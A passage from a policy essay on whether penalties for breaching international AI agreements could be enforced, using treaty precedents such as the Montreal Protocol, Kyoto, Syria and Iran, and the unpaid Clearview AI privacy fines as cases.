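*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties between sovereign states, which no higher authority can enforce. In one of its models, the parties can renegotiate after a breach. The damage has already been done, and punishing the violator would hurt the other parties too, so they are tempted to forgive it and start again. A violator who foresees this has little to fear. Barrett concluded that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because few countries have frontier developers.

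Self-interest can also give states a reason to punish. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of the tariffs the United States put on imported steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the tariffs, which entitled the European Union to retaliate. The EU drew up a list of politically sensitive goods to target, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state President George W. Bush needed to win in 2004. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the EU's tariffs were due to start. The threat was credible because European producers would have welcomed the EU's tariffs.

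Punishing an AI developer would seldom be so attractive to the countries imposing the penalty. Suppose that cutting off a violator would be worth 5 to each of ten countries, but one of them supplies the violator's chips and would lose 8 in sales. The group as a whole would gain 42, but the supplier would lose 3, so it would keep selling unless the others compensated it. Since the essential chip companies are in only a few countries, those countries would bear most of the cost of punishing violators. None of the proposals for withholding chips described so far includes a fund to compensate them.

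*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a case in which the punisher does have a reason to act. Two rival countries agree to pause frontier AI, and the penalty for cheating is that the other country starts racing again, as in the verification-based agreements that Aarne and Petrie favour. In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and the one that keeps pausing gets 0.6. An honest country that discovers the cheating in time will resume racing, because 1.0 is better than 0.6.

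With that threat in place, monitors need to catch only 32% of attempts to cheat in time. A country that cheated would then get 2.5 on average, no more than it gets by complying. As Gan acknowledges, any attempt a country still made would have a 68% chance of success, which is a poor safeguard if one success could be catastrophic.

The threat to resume racing is also less credible the more dangerous AI is. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe if one country races and 40% if both do. With the other values unchanged, resuming stops being worthwhile once the risk from a two-sided race passes about 53%. In Gan's separate simulation of two countries racing at full speed, the risk is 80%, so the threat would not be credible. A government that believes racing is this dangerous would need another way to punish cheating.

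The threat of a penalty also weakens over time. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch the leader, but one that cheats after two years needs less than 6. Monitors then have to work faster, which costs more, and in the example the countries no longer find monitoring worth the cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes any agreement impossible. The exact durations come from invented payoffs and aren't forecasts, but the direction of these effects is plausible.

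A country would sometimes pause without any penalty. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. If both are afraid enough of losing control, both pause. If they are almost level and each cares more about winning, both race, even if they know the race will probably end in ruin. In a third case, the leader pauses but the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. A penalty could help most in that case, particularly if the leader controls the follower's chip supply. When the rivals are level, each would have to punish the other while racing against it.

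### High compliance can mean easy rules

Many international lawyers would say this puts too much weight on punishment. States keep most of their treaty promises most of the time, usually without any threat. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that breaches mostly result from vague rules, weak administrations or changed circumstances, and that help and discussion work better than sanctions.

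Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but offer a different explanation, which is that governments mostly choose to sign treaties that require little change. The paper compares this to a school orchestra that plays few wrong notes after losing most of its rehearsals, because it has switched to easier music. It calls a treaty "deep" if it makes states behave very differently from how they would without it.

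In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a while. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a tariff cut of 5%. But even permanent retaliation could support a cut of only about 37%, because larger cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of the treaty.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was deep, and its members cheated on it. It let the United States convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but both were closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules more systematically. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and that domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about.

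Perfect compliance with the Paris Call would therefore be weak evidence that AI agreements can work without penalties, because the declaration asks for little that its signatories weren't already doing. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be among the deepest agreements governments have ever signed. If Downs and colleagues are right, it would need far stronger enforcement than the treaties people usually cite as precedents.

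### The ozone treaty, where the threat was enough

The first of those precedents is often the Montreal Protocol. It requires its members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone. It also bans members from trading those chemicals, or products that contain them, with countries that haven't joined. Barrett wrote in 2008 that members had never needed to impose the ban, because the threat was enough to persuade countries to join.

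The threat was credible because the ban helped the countries that would impose it. Without it, production could move to a country outside the treaty, and members would lose business while the ozone layer would be no better off. Members also paid poorer countries to comply, and had put $2.27 billion into a fund for this by July 2007.

Experts have disagreed about how much credit the treaty deserves. Barrett's 1994 paper doubted that it had achieved much more than countries would have done anyway, and Downs and colleagues quote that passage to support their argument. By 2008 he thought the treaty had, as a side effect, reduced greenhouse gases by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had aimed for. Changes to the treaty help reconcile these views. The original 1987 text only halved CFC production, and many producers were already cutting back. Members then tightened it repeatedly,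 and the trade ban was in place before the rules became demanding.

The treaty has a separate procedure for members that break the rules. A committee examines the case and recommends a response to the full meeting of parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend privileges. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties restricted its CFC exports and tied financial help to regular reporting. Russia objected, but it closed its last CFC plants in 2000 with foreign money.

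A later case ended with even less pressure. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government disputed the scale but cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell sharply. The parties never formally declared China in breach. This is a success for the gentler approach of Chayes and Chayes, though China had little reason to defend factories that made an obsolete foam ingredient.

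### Kyoto, where the violator set its own penalty

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to keep its emissions in 2008–12 at 6% below their 1990 level. By 2005 they were about 30% above the target.

Barrett explained in 2008 why the Kyoto Protocol's penalty wouldn't deter anyone. A country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But no limit applied without the country's consent, so it could insist on a next-period limit generous enough to cancel the penalty. If it missed that limit too, the extra cuts would be carried forward again. The penalty also wasn't legally binding, because that required an amendment that the parties never adopted.

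Canada gave notice of withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the target period ended, so nobody could formally find that Canada had missed its target. Canada drew some criticism for leaving, but staying in and buying enough foreign emission credits to comply would have cost about C$14 billion, according to its environment minister, Peter Kent.

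The one Kyoto penalty that other countries could impose was to bar a violator from trading emission permits. Barrett doubted that they would use it against a large trader, because barring a big seller would raise prices for every buyer and barring a big buyer would hurt every seller. An enforcement panel did suspend several countries over faulty emissions accounts, starting with Greece in April 2008. Greece got its trading rights back that November after fixing the problem. The penalty worked quickly against small traders on a technical point, but nobody tested it on a large trader.

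An AI treaty that was easy to leave would encourage states to avoid penalties by withdrawing, as Canada did. The annotated MIRI draft would require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters first, and would keep the threat of force in place afterwards. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because a country outside the agreement could build a frontier data centre in about that time. Four months is reasonable protection against being overtaken by an outsider, but most of the investigations described here have taken longer.

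### Syria, where a veto protected the violator

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. The Security Council warned that it would impose measures if Syria broke its promises.

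Syria broke the ban on chemical weapons. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the government for several attacks, including one with sarin that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed sanctions in the Security Council and then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The OPCW's members voted to give the organisation its own power to assign blame, and in April 2020 it found the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017. In April 2021, four years after Khan Shaykhun, the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, a penalty that would have little effect on a government fighting for survival.

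The United States acted outside the treaty, firing missiles at a Syrian airbase in 2017 and striking again in 2018 with Britain and France. Known chemical attacks became much rarer after that, but the Syrian government had also retaken most of the rebel areas around Damascus, so the strikes may explain only part of the decline. The OPCW got proper access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

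The threat of force against Syria in 2013 removed more chemical weapons than any penalty that followed. It succeeded partly because Russia helped negotiate the deal to remove them. Once Russia decided to protect Syria, further proof of guilt barely changed what the Security Council did. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if a violator had an ally with a veto, and the problem would be worse if the violator held the veto itself.

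### North Korea and Iran, where penalties came late

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids every other member to acquire them. In 1993 the IAEA's governing board found North Korea in breach because it wouldn't let inspectors resolve doubts about its plutonium. The Security Council only asked it to reconsider. A 1994 deal froze the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors, but it collapsed in 2002 over suspicions of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, giving one day's notice instead of the three months the treaty requires.

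The UN first imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb and more than 13 years after the finding. The sanctions have since become some of the toughest in the world. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, cites them as evidence that most countries will stop helping a dangerous programme when the Security Council tells them to, though he notes that some countries have violated them. The sanctions haven't stopped North Korea's programme. By 2025 researchers credited the country with about 50 warheads. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions. The UN still doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to Finke, but this has made no visible difference.

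Iran's case began in a similar way but has included almost every kind of penalty. After the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, UN, American and European sanctions badly damaged its economy. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and much closer inspection in return for relief, which is the best evidence from these cases that sanctions can change a determined state's behaviour. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran then enriched uranium far beyond the limits. A government that saw this will doubt that complying ends a penalty.

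Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a complaint from any participant would bring back the old UN sanctions automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. No permanent member could therefore use its veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China said the move was invalid and declined to apply the sanctions, and the procedure couldn't make them stop trading with Iran.

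The latest round of the Iran dispute shows how slow the official process is. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found that Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. According to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), the board didn't report the breach to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act.

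The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, but it also ended most of the monitoring. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency can no longer verify where that uranium is. Iran told it in November that talks on inspections could not continue while the United States was threatening more attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

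Iranian politicians are also discussing whether to leave the treaty. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for a review of Iran's membership on 12 November, Xinhua reported. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described a similar debate in parliament a day later. By 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee was saying that members were ready to pass an emergency withdrawal law, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il.

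Bombing a data centre might have a similar result. The attackers would destroy chips but could miss copies of the model, and the inspectors who might have found those copies would probably have to leave. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence of this kind would at most slow AI development and risk military escalation. Iran's missing uranium is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

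### How much of this carries over to AI

The ozone treaty is the most successful of these cases and probably the least like AI. Scher compares the CFC market at the time of the treaty, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. The second figure is 400 times the first, much more than the "one and a half orders of magnitude" (about 30 times) he mentions. But a market's size is normally measured by a year's sales, whereas a stock market value reflects all the future profits investors expect. Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion, 13 times the CFC market before allowing for inflation. Nvidia has grown since then and is only one company, so the true gap is probably between 13 and 400 times.

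Substitutes matter more than the size of the market. Barrett points out that the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. A developer that can't train a frontier model has nothing comparable to sell. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers limiting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. It adds that intrusive inspections like the IAEA's have applied largely to regional powers.

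The nuclear cases are therefore a reasonable guide to how the United States and China might treat a third country that broke an AI agreement, provided both wanted to stop it. They would probably punish the country eventually, and it would probably suffer, but they might act much too late. The IAEA took nearly 15 months to move from a finding to a referral, longer than Gan's imaginary follower needs to catch up with the leader.

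None of these cases shows a treaty forcing a great power to give up something it badly wanted. The steel dispute comes closest, but the tariffs were a minor policy that Bush could drop without much loss. The WTO's system has since broken down. Members had designed it so that the losing side could no longer block a ruling, but the United States refused to approve new appeal judges. Since December 2019 there have been too few to hear a case, so a government that loses can again block a ruling by appealing. Finke expects great powers in an AI agreement to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless they have a way to switch off each other's chips. Reputation can be valuable to a country that needs trading partners, but concern for it is unlikely to restrain a government that thinks superintelligence would let it do without them.

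Scher does mention that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. That difference helps, but it restrains only governments that believe in the danger before they have proof.

### What would settle the dispute

The most important unknown in the penalty model is the gain from cheating. If the gain is 0.35, a wide range of penalties works. With the other values unchanged, no penalty works if the gain is above about 1.95. Researchers could narrow the plausible range by estimating what a lead of three, six or twelve months has been worth to a developer in sales and market value. The military value would be harder to estimate, and for governments it is probably the larger part of the gain.

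A simple exercise could test whether states would be willing to punish a violator. Officials from several countries would receive the same evidence of an imaginary breach, but half would be told the violator was an ally and half that it was a rival. If the penalties they recommended depended mainly on that difference, better inspections would do little to make the threat credible. Officials may be more willing to punish in an exercise than in office, so a finding that they favored allies would be more informative than a finding that they did not.

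The first large fine under the EU's AI Act against an American developer would be a better test, because it would expose the EU to American retaliation. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an advertising case in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. If the Commission imposed an AI fine and upheld it under a similar threat, that would be good evidence that regulators in at least one large market will enforce their rules despite the risk of retaliation.

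Governments could also avoid Kyoto's mistake by collecting the penalty in advance. Each member would pay a deposit into a fund controlled by the others, and would lose it if an agreed panel found a breach. Nobody would have to start a trade war or persuade the violator to punish itself. Money alone wouldn't stop a state that expected to win the AI race, but the amount Washington and Beijing were willing to deposit would be a fair measure of how serious they were about keeping the rules.

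## Can a penalty reach a violator in another country?

Governments that agree on a penalty and want to impose it may still be unable to enforce it against a violator in another country. A regulator can fine a foreign company, but it can't send officials abroad to collect the money from the company's bank account.

In a hypothetical case, a developer incorporated in country A trains its models in a rented data centre in B and sells an AI agent through a cloud company in C. The agent breaks into a hospital network in D and shuts it down for three days. The hospital loses €6 million, and D's regulator fines the developer €30 million. The developer has plenty of money in A, but no office or bank account in D.

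### Making a rule, judging a case and enforcing the result

Lawyers separate a state's power to make a rule, its power to judge a case under that rule, and its power to enforce the judgment. D can make it illegal for anyone, anywhere, to attack its hospitals, because the harm happens on its territory. Its courts can often judge the case even if the developer never appears in court, as long as they notify the developer and give it a chance to reply. But D can normally enforce the judgment only within its own territory.

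The classic case began in 1926, when a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. Turkey arrested the French officer on watch when the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, and convicted him. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey had been entitled to prosecute him. It also ruled that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission. If the officer had stayed in France, Turkish police could not lawfully have gone there to arrest him. Later treaties changed the rule on collisions, but the limit on enforcement still applies.

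The table gives what each country in the example could do alone, assuming it has passed suitable laws.

| Country | What it can order, seize or block | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| A (incorporation) | Order the company to stop, withdraw its licence, take a fine from its accounts, prosecute its directors | Evidence of the harm from D and the agent's activity records from C |
| B (training) | Halt the training, seize the developer's equipment and any copies of the model there | Proof that the developer broke a rule that B recognises |
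| C (cloud service) | Order the cloud company to stop running the agent, freeze revenue it holds for the developer | Evidence from D that this agent caused the harm |
| D (harm) | Fine the developer, ban local customers from using the agent, seize money they owe the developer, arrest managers who visit | Records from C, and help from A to collect the fine and stop the agent |

D has the strongest reason to act but the least power to do so. If customers in D owe the developer €2 million, D can collect that money without help, but it covers only a fifteenth of the fine. C could stop most sales with a single order to the cloud company, and A could do almost anything to the developer. But neither country has been harmed, and A collects taxes from the developer. B could seize the copies of the model in the data centre, though the developer probably keeps others elsewhere.

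### Why courts rarely collect foreign fines

D could ask a court in A to collect the €30 million, but the court would probably refuse. John Marshall, Chief Justice of the United States, wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." A fine enforces a government's policy, so a judge who collected D's fine would be using A's officials to enforce a policy that A's voters never approved. The judge would also have to collect every other foreign fine, including one for insulting a president, or else decide which foreign governments deserve help, a decision most judges would rather leave to diplomats.

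Courts are more willing to enforce foreign awards of compensation than foreign fines. Most American states have laws that let their courts enforce foreign awards of money but exclude fines and taxes. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which the EU and the United Kingdom have joined, likewise covers civil and commercial cases but not administrative ones. The hospital might therefore recover its €6 million in A even if D's fine stayed unpaid. The drafters of an AI agreement could use this by giving victims a right to sue. That right wouldn't help with a breach that has no victim yet, such as an unauthorised training run.

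A treaty could require A to collect D's fines. But treaties bind states, and a company usually doesn't have to obey one until its own country has made it national law. In the United Kingdom that takes an Act of Parliament. In the United States some treaties apply directly and others don't. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that American authorities had broken a treaty by not telling arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate, and ordered a review of their cases. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that Texas didn't have to comply because Congress had not made the judgment binding in American courts, and Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August.

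Each member of an AI agreement would therefore need a law that defines the breach, gives a regulator power over companies, and specifies when courts should enforce a foreign decision. If A signed the agreement but never passed such a law, D would have a legal complaint against A but still could not enforce a penalty against the developer.

### The Clearview fines

The clearest real test involves Clearview AI, an American company that copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police. It says it has collected more than 60 billion images. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people inside it, and several regulators decided that Clearview did.

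Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring its order. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). The fines total €95.7 million.

Clearview had paid none of it by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom with Italy's IrpiMedia. Greece's foreign ministry sent the notice to the consulate in New York, which couldn't deliver it and reported that "no representative showed up to receive it". Italian officials had the same trouble, and government lawyers advised them to hire an American law firm. No treaty between the United States and EU countries covers such fines. A Greek official told Solomon that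 the regulator had chosen the maximum fine to name and shame the company, and didn't expect to collect the money.

Clearview says that it has no offices or customers in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it, but it never challenged the EU decisions in court, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. The regulators have so far won every case by default without collecting anything.

European regulators and privacy campaigners have started looking beyond Clearview AI itself to its users and managers. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using Clearview, and looked into whether the company's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to bring criminal charges against the company and its managers. The managers could face jail, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint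 in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), and could be arrested if they travelled to Europe. The threat might keep executives out of Europe, but it wouldn't by itself remove Europeans' data from the database.

### The British case

Clearview did contest its penalty in the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's clients were foreign police forces and government agencies.

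The Upper Tribunal largely reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the tribunal found Clearview's work is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, and that serving foreign governments does not put the company beyond British law. The judges sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules. In December 2025 they let the company appeal.

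The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. According to a filing by Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO, Clearview has to persuade the judges that it doesn't monitor people itself (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). It must then show either that its work is unrelated to its clients' monitoring or that working for foreign states exempts it. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

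Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. This is plausible, because Clearview's former chief executive has said the company can't tell from a photograph which country someone comes from. Obeying one country's order might therefore mean deleting much of the database, so the order is a far bigger threat than the £7.5 million fine.

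More than four years after the fine, the two sides are still arguing about whether British law applies at all. If the ICO wins, it will then have to win on the substance and collect from a company that has no presence in the UK, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out. A win would still be useful to other regulators, because an AI developer that sells to foreign intelligence agencies could otherwise claim the same exemption.

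American courts, which are in A's position in the example, have had more effect on Clearview than several countries in D's position, whose efforts failed. In a 2022 settlement in Illinois, the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, because Clearview couldn't afford a large cash payment.

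### When the company has something to lose locally

A company with offices and bank accounts in Europe can't ignore a regulator as Clearview has, but it can delay payment. Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles many of the largest cases because American technology companies often have their European headquarters in Dublin. It has levied about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half a percent, by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). That is hardly better than the result against Clearview.

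Irish fines are delayed for a different reason. They become payable only after a court confirms them, and companies appeal. If Ireland wins, it has assets to seize, whereas Greece could win every appeal and still have nothing to collect from Clearview. But a company benefits from delay even if it eventually pays. Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator fined Google €403 million in September 2026. If Google paid after five years without interest, and could earn 5% a year on the money until then, the delay would be worth about €87 million to it today.

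Fines from the European Commission are harder to delay. An appeal doesn't suspend a Commission competition fine, so a company that appeals normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The same approach should work for the Commission's fines under the AI Act.

Brazil got much quicker results in 2024. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, blocked the social network X on 30 August after it closed its Brazilian office and failed to name a legal representative. He had also frozen the local accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk controls along with X. The court took about 18 million reais from the two companies. X then appointed a representative, obeyed the court's orders to block certain accounts and paid its remaining fines. It was back online on 8 October, less than six weeks after the block.

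Brazil succeeded because X wanted its Brazilian users back, whereas Clearview had no European customers to lose. Brazil's action against Starlink also shows how such powers can go too far, since Starlink was a separate company with other shareholders and had not committed X's violations. If the imaginary developer had a sister company in D, D's regulator would be tempted to act against that company in the same way.

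### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened a binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Some countries outside Europe can also join the treaty.

The Council of Europe (2024) text requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have measures to assess and reduce risks, to document important systems well enough that people can challenge decisions based on them, and to let those people complain to an authority. They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or moratorium.

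These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the same principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose to take other measures. The EU declared that it would meet its obligation through the AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

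The convention's exemptions are broad. It doesn't cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It also exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The convention might therefore apply to a test like OpenAI's in July 2026, since the agents reportedly reached customers' data.

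The Council of Europe text requires each party to provide remedies under its own law and set up an independent body to oversee compliance. A Conference of the Parties would discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes. Parties would report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference would have no power to fine a company or impose trade sanctions for a breach, and any party can leave with about three months' notice.

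Suppose A, B, C and D had all joined. Patients whose rights were harmed in the attack could complain to an authority in A, if A's law gave them a remedy against private companies. D could complain to the conference that A's oversight was too weak. But the €30 million fine would be no easier to collect.

The convention was not in force in December 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories in late October, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. Only the EU had ratified, in May, and it isn't a member of the Council. The convention takes effect at least three months after the required ratifications, so even if four more signatories had ratified the day after that listing, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

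The treaty is useful for penalties mainly as a basis for further agreements. Its preamble allows for these on specific issues, and one could require members to recognise each other's fines. The countries that agreed to such a requirement would probably be the ones that already cooperate.

### When national laws conflict

A might forbid its developer to do what D demands. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. When laws conflict in this way, companies often obey the country with the bigger market. After the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, most large European companies left Iran despite the EU statute, because they had more to lose in America.

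Governments could reduce these conflicts by agreeing to recognise each other's decisions. EU countries already collect many of one another's fines, mostly for traffic offences. They can do this because they share a top court and trust each other's judges reasonably well. Nothing similar exists for GDPR fines outside Europe. Solomon reports that a study for the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, suggested agreements with foreign regulators and treating serious violations more like cross-border crimes.

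An AI agreement could require less than general recognition. Courts in A would collect D's fines only for breaking the shared protocol, and only after checking that the developer had received notice and a fair hearing. They wouldn't have to enforce D's other AI laws, which A might regard as censorship.

A more ambitious approach would use commercial arbitration. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce private arbitrators' awards, with few grounds for refusal. A licence could require a developer to agree to arbitration and to a fixed payment for breaches. This might avoid the rule against collecting foreign fines, but nobody has tried it for AI, and a court might well treat the payment as a fine.

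### Getting evidence across borders

Before D can punish anyone, it has to prove that the developer's agent attacked the hospital. The best evidence is probably in the cloud company's records in C. In a criminal case, D could use mutual legal assistance, in which one country formally asks another to obtain evidence.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime has the most developed system for this. D asks an office in C, which is on call day and night, to have the records preserved. C's authorities order the cloud company to keep the records for at least 60 days while D prepares a formal request for them. C can refuse if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty or security. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States, but China and Russia haven't.

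Cross-border enforcement works, though often slowly. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented to attack others, but it was active again by November. President Barack Obama's review group on surveillance reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. A secret training run could take only six weeks, so it could finish long before such a request was answered.

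The request also has to concern a crime, and many countries help only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law. The hospital break-in might qualify if prosecutors could show someone intended it. Exceeding a compute threshold wouldn't qualify unless both countries had made it a crime. An AI agreement would therefore need its own channel between regulators, with much shorter deadlines.

Regulators can also investigate together. The British and Australian privacy regulators opened a joint investigation of Clearview in 2020, shared what they found and separately concluded that the company had broken their countries' laws. Sharing the investigation saved some work but didn't solve the problem of enforcement. France's regulator has reportedly sought help from the US Federal Trade Commission, but Solomon notes that such help depends on what the foreign agency is willing and legally able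 to do.

Secrecy is harder to overcome when a government wants to protect the company. WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group in an American court in 2019. Leaked documents reported by *The Guardian* and other newspapers in 2024 suggest that Israeli officials seized files from NSO to keep them out of the case. The judge later penalised NSO for failing to hand over evidence and ruled that it was liable. A court can act without the missing files, but only if it already has enough evidence to make their absence look suspicious.

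### Companies that relocate

If B enforced a strict compute threshold, the developer could rent a data centre elsewhere. Moving the company out of A would be harder, because its staff, investors and contracts are there, but a small firm can do it cheaply. Solomon reports that PimEyes, another facial-recognition service, is believed to be registered in Belize.

The usual remedy is to make foreign companies appoint a local representative. The GDPR requires one, and so does the AI Act for most foreign developers of general-purpose models. But Clearview never appointed one. After the European Data Protection Board finished its guidelines on the GDPR's reach, the law firm Adams and Reese wrote in *GDPR Guidelines Finalized, but How Will They Be Enforced for Non-EU Companies?* that it was still unclear how authorities would deal with a company that failed to appoint a representative.

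A representative may not be much help in collecting a fine, either. According to Mondaq's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on the territorial scope*, the guidelines treat representatives as a channel for enforcement and make them directly liable only for their own duties, such as keeping records. This limit encourages firms to act as representatives, but it also mostly protects their assets from fines against the companies they represent. Brazil succeeded with X by combining the requirement to appoint a representative with a credible threat to block the platform.

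D could instead require a deposit from the developer before letting it enter the market. A deposit of €30 million would have covered the whole fine, but a developer that earns €2 million a year in D would probably stay away. Twenty countries like D could share one deposit and require the developer to top it up after each fine. They would have to agree on who can draw on it, but that is much easier than collecting fines from the developer abroad.

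Governments are also trying to make hidden money easier to seize. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that eight countries and the EU have signed a treaty on confiscating criminal assets. The treaty is too new to have a record, and it wouldn't help collect an ordinary regulatory fine. But if several countries made serious AI breaches a crime, a treaty like this could let them trace and seize what the violator had earned.

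### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that someone controls the model. If the developer had published the model's weights, the attacker could have run the model on its own computers in a fifth country. C's order to the cloud company would then have achieved little. A could have fined the developer for publishing the weights but couldn't have made it take back the copies.

In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, its first widely used language model. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but copies kept circulating. A court order would have had the same limit, since a website can remove its own copy but not the thousands that people have already saved.

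Removing a model from the main download sites can still make it harder for casual users to find. Countries can also forbid cloud companies to run it, which matters more for a large model because few people own enough chips to run one well. Neither measure would stop a capable attacker with its own hardware. Only a rule that applies before publication could do that, such as mandatory testing with a penalty large enough to make developers wait for the results. The rule would also need to cover theft, because someone could steal and publish weights that a developer stored carelessly.

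### Military systems

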